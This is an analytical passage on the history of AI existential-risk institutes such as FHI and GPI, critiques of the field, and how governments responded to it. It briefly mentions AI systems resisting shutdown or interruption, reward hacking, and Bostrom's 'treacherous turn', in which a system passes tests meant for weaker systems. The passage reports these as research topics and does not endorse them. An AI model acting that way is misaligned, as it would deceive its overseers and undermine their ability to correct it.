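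FHI's staff mostly blame bureaucracy for the closure. One of its administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg also complains that the university made it almost impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, and that this sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups. He may well be right, but strict hiring standards were also part of what made an Oxford post worth having.

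The staff give good evidence that Oxford was slow, but slowness alone does not explain a freeze, which somebody had to decide on. Several staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. Bostrom says that more and more rules followed, and that he wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. The trouble was already visible in 2019, when staff held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute. Many of them named administrative problems, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

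Other former staff put more of the blame on FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he ran the Cambridge centre, wrote in a comment quoted by Ough that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty criticised staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These offences were small, but each made work for the faculty's office, and by all accounts Bostrom spent little time maintaining good relations with the philosophers.

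Sandberg concedes much of this in his final report, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics", made serious mistakes in how it communicated with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure after it had grown too big for it. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, is harsher. In Ough's book, she calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic and says that stubbornness may suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment. She also thinks much of the research was poor. Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt admired the institute but reached similar conclusions about how it treated the university, which makes their criticism harder to discount than hers.

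Bowerman's explanation is that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas". FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have "much regard for it". This account is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A faculty will tolerate a lot of extra paperwork from a group whose work it admires, but the philosophers were looking after dozens of people who had no duty to teach and often wrote for readers outside philosophy.

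Critics of Bostrom suspected that the email was the real reason for the closure. Bostrom says he asked the university and was told it was not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The dates support him on the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed and the email came out. Someone the university had consulted about FHI's future before the email affair wrote in an EA Forum thread, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" by then. The scandals could still have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023 by giving cautious people at Oxford new reasons to keep away when FHI needed allies there. The university would have found it awkward to admit this a few months after clearing Bostrom.

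At a pub gathering after FHI closed, Ord called its end "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Most likely, FHI and the faculty wanted different things from research, and FHI's poor management exhausted what patience the philosophers had. The slow procedures made every dispute worse, and by 2023 few people at Oxford had much to gain by rescuing the institute.

### The Global Priorities Institute

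Like FHI, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, came under Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and moved into Trajan House. It studied how to do the most good, and much of its work concerned existential risk and the long-term future. FHI's main donor, Open Philanthropy, also gave GPI £2,065,000 and later another £2,395,000 in two grants.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was closer to an ordinary academic department. Its first director, Hilary Greaves, built up a community of philosophers and economists, as her successor, Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. GPI's publications list includes staff papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and former members of its economics training programme went on to places such as Stanford and MIT.

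Some of GPI's papers continued work begun at FHI and MIRI. Thornley published "The Shutdown Problem" in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and has proposed solving the problem with machines that do not rank every pair of options. Even philosophers who thought longtermism was badly mistaken could recognise GPI's work as philosophy, and the institute also employed critics of the field. Thorstad's attack on the singularity hypothesis and his "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", which appeared in *Ethics*, were both GPI papers.

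FHI's fundraising had been frozen since 2020, but Open Philanthropy made its last two grants to GPI after February 2023, partly through Oxford University. Oxford evidently had no general objection to the subject or the donor, which supports the explanations based on FHI's own conduct and the kind of work it produced.

Ough described GPI in 2024 and again in his 2025 book as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It gave no reason in its closing notice, so the cause might have been money, staffing or the faculty. GPI had published many papers in leading journals, but they did not secure it a permanent place at Oxford, and FHI lasted almost three times as long despite its quarrels.

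### Where the people and the research went

Bostrom left university life and told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". After the closure, his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI and became its chief mathematician. Drexler continued to work on AI strategy.

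Ord stayed at Oxford for a while, studying AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he was working with Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.

Research on whether AI systems could be conscious, which FHI had taken up in its last years, continued at GPI until July 2025. Patrick Butlin, who led a 2023 report on the subject that FHI counts among its key papers, was on GPI's staff when he published further work on it. AI Impacts, which had also begun at FHI, was still publishing surveys in 2026.

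Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking about a future of AI that enhances human flourishing". Ough assumes the university meant the lab to replace FHI. None of the lab's staff came from FHI, and the announcement gave much more attention to classical philosophy.

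## Disputes over the field's funding, openness and methods

In December 2021, about a year into the freeze at Oxford, Carla Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a long attack on their own field's methods. Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that scholars should study human extinction, but they thought the usual approach was unfit for the purpose and might even make a catastrophe more likely.

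Other critics have examined the field's culture, origins, donors and isolation. Some of their objections, if correct, are reasons to think it less likely that AI could destroy humanity. Others concern who studies the danger, who funds them and whose wishes count, and these could be correct even if the danger is real.

### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to Bostrom's early papers. They describe it as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think people should create as much total well-being as possible, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one that does most for the very distant future.

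Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these views, though they concede that an unusual view may still be right. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24.

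Cremer and Kemp also object to the definition of existential risk, partly because Bostrom's version includes a permanent halt to technological development. Ord speaks more neutrally of humanity's "longterm potential". He thinks people should first make themselves safe and then decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what it consists of. They also ask how much of it people would have to lose, and how permanently, before the loss counted as existential.

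This is a sound criticism of the concept, and it affects the surveys too. Two researchers who gave a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable may have had very different futures in mind. But the criticism barely weakens the argument that AI could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories condemn extinction, and they want scholars to study it separately from the question of which futures are best. People can also take the risk of extinction seriously without accepting longtermism, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, even if future generations aren't counted.

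Cremer and Kemp's complaint about how the field compares dangers bears more directly on whether its claims are true. Bostrom and Ord mostly ask whether each hazard could destroy humanity on its own. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether their response could make things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption, for instance, could be catastrophic if it hit infrastructure that much of the world relied on. Cremer and Kemp think that people who look for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". AI ranks high in such a search because there is little evidence to rule out the worst stories about it, whereas decades of data limit what anyone can claim about the climate. They are right that a lack of evidence is no reason to rank a danger higher, but it is also no reason to dismiss one.

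Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of treating technology as unstoppable. Bostrom and Ord would rather speed up protective inventions than ban dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp point to a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. The treaty shows that countries can give up a technology, but few companies stood to make money from changing the weather, so it is a weak guide to whether countries would give up AI.

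Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do to prevent a catastrophe. In his "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anybody about to devastate civilisation. Cremer and Kemp answer the defence that this is a thought experiment by noting that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk. Their fear that an autocrat could use such ideas is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Bostrom is wrong about how dangerous technology could become.

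Their remedy is to recruit researchers with more varied values and to put policy proposals before assemblies of ordinary citizens. An assembly could decide well how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits of AI, but it would be less useful for finding out whether a learning system will resist shutdown. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, from 2000, made a similar distinction in a dispute over physics experiments. The laboratories had let the scientists they consulted decide what chance of catastrophe was acceptable, and these scientists' personal standards might not have matched the public's. Physicists know more than other people about how likely such an accident is, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

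### The authors' account of pressure, and a reply

Cremer later described the background in a 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. By 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense", and she found it exhausting to disagree with effective altruists about their core assumptions. The forum post *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* quotes the pair as saying they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. It adds that several senior figures in the field tried to prevent the paper's publication.

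This account gives only one side and is partly second-hand. Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't tell whether the senior figures made threats or only advised against a paper they thought was bad. Cremer and Kemp did publish, under the names of both institutes, and they thank almost two dozen reviewers for their suggestions. Even so, young researchers on short contracts in a small field with few funders have good reason to avoid offending its senior members, whether or not anyone threatens them.

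Cremer later proposed that effective altruists make their decisions more democratically. The notes to Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast interview with her and Kemp, list a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Donors may indeed spend their money as they like, but this doesn't address the worry that a few of them might decide which questions a whole field studies.

### Culture and ancestry

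*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is an outside study of how people who work on AI safety form and maintain a community. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

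Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers posted on the forums about making those models safer. At each stage she learns what matters from people who learned it in the same places. If many researchers have a history like hers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

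The researchers chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that the AI risk community is unusually closed. Particle physicists also train one another, attend the same meetings and share methods. To count against the community's claims about AI, the study would have to show that its forums and prizes filtered out good objections. Karnofsky posted his critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, one of those forums, and got a respectful hearing, which suggests that the forums did not always filter out such objections.

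Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in 2024, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro summarise in *Whose Safety?* (2026). Gebru and Torres group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, particularly its ideas about IQ, and compare their visions of a perfect future or extinction to religious beliefs about paradise and apocalypse.

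Part of this ancestry is beyond dispute, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians list and Bostrom's first definition of existential risk used transhumanist categories. But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons or learn it from disreputable people. The ancestry is also incomplete, because Turing and Good described the danger decades before the Extropians list existed, and Russell came to it from AI research.

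Critics can still use the field's intellectual ancestry to decide which assumptions to examine. If early enthusiasts adopted the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, later writers may have repeated it without checking. Davis objected to that assumption in Bostrom's book without mentioning eugenics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warns against the oversimplified belief that everyone who works on AI safety is a strong longtermist.

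Silva and Oduro mainly ask whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it would be equally true of extinction by an asteroid, and it doesn't show how to divide money between present harms and a catastrophe that may never happen. Silva and Oduro believe researchers treat harm to black people as mere bias because of who suffers it. If they are right, the field has the wrong priorities, but that does not make a machine less likely to escape control.

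### How few donors there were

Cremer and Kemp list the field's main donors as of December 2021. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk. It had given another $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. They also note that Elon Musk, another donor, sat on CSER's advisory board.

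The centres depended on Open Philanthropy to different degrees. Its two grants make up roughly 70% of the known awards to FHI between 2006 and 2018. At Berkeley, it had given about 95% of the total from the centre's three largest listed donors by 2022, though that list omits public grants. CSER relied more on the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is not part of effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy argued in its defence that philanthropists very often start new fields by funding academic centres. Much of what it paid for, such as posts, doctoral students and workshops, is ordinary in any young subject. Unusually, though, it counted FHI's shared values in the institute's favour. People building a new field would also normally hope to attract more varied funders as it matured, but FHI's funding became less varied. All of its known large awards before 2017 came from sources other than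 Open Philanthropy.

Reliance on a few donors does not affect whether an argument, such as a proof about Q-learning, is valid. But donors influence which arguments people have time to work out, so a large number of papers that take AI risk seriously is poor evidence that the risk is serious. The best reply is that the same donors also funded dissent. Thorstad wrote his attack on the singularity hypothesis at an institute that Open Philanthropy funded, and Cremer wrote her own critique at another.

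Other critics make the same complaint about all of computer science. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the issue of *First Monday* that included the study of AI safety's culture. They think "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, academics who replaced philanthropic funding with industry funding would still depend on a narrow group of patrons.

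### Separation from AI ethics and from mainstream AI

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often these researchers write papers with people in AI safety. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if safety and ethics authors had chosen partners at random.

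The separation is real, but the headline exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between the communities, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within one community. The headline calculation therefore seems to use only two groups. Yet 51% of the authors had published on both subjects, and the calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to one side.

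Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the safety and ethics communities depend on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few academics writing many papers with many colleagues. Their better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, against 21.5% with random labels.

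Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than their co-authorship. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from the safety literature, including preprints. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 as constructive attempts to connect the fields. It classified another 32 as attempts to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to fall into this group.

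The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But its scoring can't detect a refusal, because any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark for engagement. An engineer writing about one component of a neural network, for example, may have nothing to say about hiring discrimination. Without similar scores for other pairs of neighbouring fields, nobody can say whether 95.4% is high.

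AI safety research has moved much closer to mainstream AI. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). They also found that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, whereas none of the founding papers on AI risk appeared at such conferences.

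But few of these papers are about catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods of controlling an untrustworthy system. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) likewise found that much of the safety literature concerned safe reinforcement learning. Machine-learning researchers are working on problems that matter whether or not superintelligence is coming, so the growth in papers does not show that they accept the argument about extinction.

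Some ethicists fear that attention to extinction takes resources away from present harms. The conference papers don't support this fear, since ethics papers also grew in number, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and kept their share of the total. These counts do not measure money or politicians' attention, for which competition may be stronger. Silva and Oduro also found that 77.8% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 11.3% of safety abstracts. Part of this gap arises because their rules did not count a reference to catastrophic risk alone. The rules less easily explain why they found no safety abstract that named black communities.

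Better links with mainstream AI do not guarantee careful checking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual system outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a small pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded. The papers did best at stating their limitations openly. A lack of independent checks is a direct reason to trust the results less, unlike the lack of contact with ethicists.

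### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can test this figure, and that it sounds scientific to people who don't know how he reached it. Newspapers have often misreported it as the chance of extinction. Ord himself called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative" and the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

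Humanity's long survival gives some evidence about the risk of natural extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 0.05% per century, which Cremer and Kemp give as the top of the range of best guesses, the chance would be 37%. This method still assumes that people today are as vulnerable as they were in the Stone Age.

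No such record exists for superintelligence, so an estimate has to come from an argument. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, proposed a way to correct for the chance that an argument is flawed, and it works for large risks as well as tiny ones. Suppose the argument for catastrophe implies a 50% risk if it is sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. Someone who gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound should put the total risk at 10.8% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%). Someone who gives it a 5% chance should put the total at about 3.5%. The two may agree on every fact about AI and differ only in how much they trust the argument, and nobody knows how to measure how much trust it deserves.

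This is a strong objection to precise figures, but it applies equally to claims that the risk is close to zero. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster is acting as though the disaster were very unlikely or impossible to prevent. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test to exclude dangers that seem too far-fetched for scholars to consider, but anyone applying it would still need a rough idea of how likely each danger was.

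A rough estimate of the risk from AGI would be enough to settle how much the case for reducing it depends on longtermism. Cremer and Kemp report that scholars usually answer worries about tiny probabilities by saying that this risk is not tiny. If it is around 1%, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. If it is one in a billion, the expected toll among them is eight deaths, and only someone who also counts enormous numbers of future people could consider it a global priority.

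## What governments and AI researchers did with the institutes' work

Governments had to decide whether existential risk from AI deserved their attention without a reliable estimate of that risk. Sandberg credits FHI with significant policy impact. He lists a talk at the United Nations, a quotation by a prime minister, and eight FHI people who were invited to present to the British parliament. But officials can invite a scholar and listen without changing anything they do. A policy, research programme or technical method shown to have come from the centres would be better evidence of influence.

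### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The AI profession first examined the danger before the Cambridge and Berkeley centres existed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. The AAAI wanted a report on "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. The 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, who later ran the poll he used to argue against Bostrom.

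The AAAI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the two meetings took place in different circumstances. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on some of their experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

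The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely these were. It also thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. The following year, Chalmers published his attempt at a rigorous version of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

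The panel had far more expertise in AI than the people it disagreed with, but its published summary gives almost no reasons for its scepticism. Two members, Selman and Michael Wellman, later moved closer to their opponents' views, joining Russell's centre at Berkeley when it opened in 2016.

### A chapter for the British government

In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) criticised the AAAI for inviting nobody to its panel who was worried about long-term risks, and for not explaining why those worries were wrong. Their chapter appeared in the evidence volume for the first annual report of Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser. The Government Office for Science published the report on 19 November 2014 (Oxford Martin School, 2014), less than five months after *Superintelligence* came out.

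The chapter includes a warning that advances in AI could give one country what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage". Beckstead and Ord were more careful with Müller and Bostrom's poll than many people who quoted it, warning readers not to take its figures at face value, partly because few researchers had replied and past predictions about AI had a mixed record. They concluded that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. They wanted deeper investigation and asked the government to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems.

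This was a modest request, and the volume carries a notice that its contents do not represent the policy of any government. Walport's office evidently thought that policymakers should read the chapter, but publishing it did not commit them to anything. The office also published the chapter with an arithmetic error. Beckstead and Ord argue that a species like *Homo erectus* would have been unlikely to last 18,000 centuries if the natural risk of extinction were above 1 in 5,000 per century. They put the chance of surviving that long at under 2%, but (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 is about 2.7%. The error does not affect their case about AI.

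Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed a page on behalf of Cambridge. They used geoengineering as their main example and mentioned AI only briefly.

### The United Nations and the parliaments

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in New York, at a side event during the General Assembly's session. Georgia's representatives and a UN institute for research on crime organised it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), and its main subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom and Max Tegmark led a briefing on AI and robotics as part of the programme. Diplomats heard the argument, but the General Assembly did not debate it. The accounts from the time describe a smaller event than Sandberg, who writes that Bostrom was invited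 to address the General Assembly, or Ough, who writes that he briefed a committee.

The eight people invited to the British parliament worked on different subjects. Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson worked on biological risks, and Michael Osborne was best known for his research on automation and jobs, so the list is not evidence that all eight warned members of parliament about superintelligence. Dafoe, who did work on AI, also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Parliamentary committees hear from witnesses who disagree with one another, so inviting someone does not mean that a committee accepts what they say.

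Ord had the most contact with senior officials. He advised the UN Secretary-General's staff on existential risk and wrote about it for the 2020 *Human Development Report*. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly. The speech was about climate change, so the quotation is evidence that the book had reached his office, but not that he had a policy on dangerous AI.

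That year Ord and others from FHI and CSER also co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Several junior FHI researchers worked in government on secondment, which probably gave them more influence than being quoted would, because they could help write policy. But Sandberg does not connect them with any particular decision.

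A photograph from 2024 shows Bostrom with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the EU's AI Act. The photograph is not evidence that Bostrom influenced the act, because negotiators had already agreed on its substance in December 2023.

### Refusals in Washington and at Stanford

In 2016 the American government considered the argument directly. The White House asked the public for views on AI and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces passages from several of them. Bostrom's response for FHI proposed four research topics that he called "shovel ready":

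- Scalable oversight: how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work.
- Interruptibility: how to stop a system from resisting human interference.
- Reward hacking: how to prevent a system from finding destructive shortcuts to its reward.
- Value learning: how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational.

He supported these with technical papers, including one by Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting AI systems and one from Russell's group. Officials could fund all four topics without agreeing that superintelligence was coming.

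The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book". But in the same response it asked for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and funding for it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

In October 2016, the government published its conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, two senior officials called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. The council's technology committee decided that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not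 the fears were justified. The committee thought the best preparation was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

MIRI called this result very promising. That is generous but not absurd. The committee recommended some of the research the centres wanted, though it refused to make their main fear a priority. Its reasoning has a serious gap, because solving present problems is good preparation only if later ones resemble them. A system heading for Bostrom's treacherous turn, for example, could pass every test designed for weaker systems. The committee could doubt that this would happen, but it needed a reason to set the possibility aside.

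The White House document discusses "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, and cites a MIRI paper on famous predictions about AI. It also reports a survey in which half the respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. These figures match the combined results of Müller and Bostrom's poll, so the government had apparently used FHI's evidence, though only the less reliable combined figures. The committee recommended repeating such surveys.

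President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was coming. He named one person who was worried about it, Elon Musk.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence would arrive by then. But it also stated, without giving an argument, that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible.

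The organisers had modelled AI100 on the AAAI panel. Five of the study's 17 authors had been on that earlier panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the study. Agreement between the two panels should therefore be discounted as much as agreement among FHI, MIRI and their donors. One of the AI100 panel's forecasts also proved poor. The panel described AI systems as specialised tools, each of which needed years of research and "a careful, unique construction". Six years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a single system that could write essays, translate and program.

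JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, dismissed the idea that AGI was a realistic danger to humanity, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

### Puerto Rico and the change among AI researchers

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI's long-term risks. FHI took part, and Sandberg calls the conference influential. An open letter released at the time called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and $10 million from Musk paid for the first grants. The letter did not mention extinction, so researchers could sign it for the same reasons the AAAI gave for wanting safety engineering.

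Selman, the AAAI panel's co-chair, described the change in opinion in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that the Future of Life Institute put online. He recalls that the panel's members had found outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. His main explanation is that machines had at last begun to see and hear. Engineers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs that assumed somebody would supply the perception, and they could now put all of those programs to use. He also mentions deep learning, which needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than researchers had in the 1980s, and heavy investment by companies such as Google and Facebook.

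Selman does not list Bostrom or the university centres among his reasons. This is strong evidence that it was progress in AI that persuaded people, because Selman had been on the sceptical panel and had no obvious motive to play down the centres' role. He is only one witness, though, and people do not always know what changed their minds.

Selman's colleagues had come to take the question of AI risk seriously because machines had improved, but some of the language they used to discuss answers came from people who had worried about it for years. In his slides on what researchers should do, Selman suggests "Friendly AI by design", which he credits to Russell. The term "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's.

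Conference papers followed a similar pattern. By 2018 researchers at FHI and Berkeley had shown that safety papers could pass review at major AI conferences, but such papers were still rare in 2020, when the growth that Silva and Oduro measured began. They became common only once other researchers were working with systems that misbehaved. By 2025 companies were selling language models to the public and needed ways to control them.

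### Comparing the dates

Policy should have changed in the years after *Superintelligence* if governments were responding to the centres' standing, or after the most visible advances in AI if they were responding to progress in the field.

| Year | University centres | Progress in AI | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | FHI is small and works mainly on other subjects | Researchers find progress disappointing | AAAI panel is sceptical |
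| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Machine perception begins to work | British adviser publishes Beckstead and Ord |
| 2016 | Berkeley centre opens | AlphaGo beats a champion at Go | White House declines to make superintelligence a priority |
| 2020–21 | Ord publishes *The Precipice*; Oxford freezes FHI's hiring | Language models improve quickly | Johnson quotes Ord |
| 2022–23 | FHI is shrinking | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Governments discuss superintelligence and plan a summit |
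| 2025 | FHI has closed | Systems continue to improve | Paris summit turns to other subjects |

The timing suggests that progress in AI did more than the institutes' work to draw governments' attention. In 2019, after five years of fame, FHI was at its largest but had received mostly invitations from governments. By September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Britain was about to hold an international summit on AI safety. At the time, FHI could not hire anyone, and its director had been suspended for much of the year.

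Officials could have seen ChatGPT as mainly a threat to jobs, privacy or elections, rather than as a sign that machines might escape human control. The Carnegie Endowment complained that the British summit centred on "safety", a word often associated with fears of superintelligence, rather than on democracy, privacy or labour. People outside the universities, including MIRI's staff, had also argued that machines might escape control, so the centres can't take all the credit for officials' concern about it. But the centres had put the argument into books and papers that officials could cite, and had trained people whom governments could call.

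According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the international conferences of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. By then, AI systems were much more capable than they had been in 2023, and nobody had refuted the argument for existential risk. Progress in AI may have been needed to get governments' attention, but it was not enough to keep it. Ministers also wanted economic growth and feared falling behind other countries.

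### Where safety research is done now

By 2025, people were working on AI safety at universities, companies, non-profits and state institutes. Published papers are a poor guide to how the work is divided among them, because the leading companies publish less than they used to and keep much of what they learn private.

Former members of the centres have gone to AI companies, non-profits, universities and government. Jan Leike worked at FHI before he became head of alignment at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic by 2024, according to Ough. Dafoe, who founded FHI's governance team, went to Google DeepMind, as did Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at Russell's centre. Dafoe's team continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit. Hadfield-Menell stayed in academia, at MIT. Jade Leung, an early member of Dafoe's team at Oxford, became chief technology officer of the institute that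 the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced AI. None of the official responses before 2023 had included such a body.

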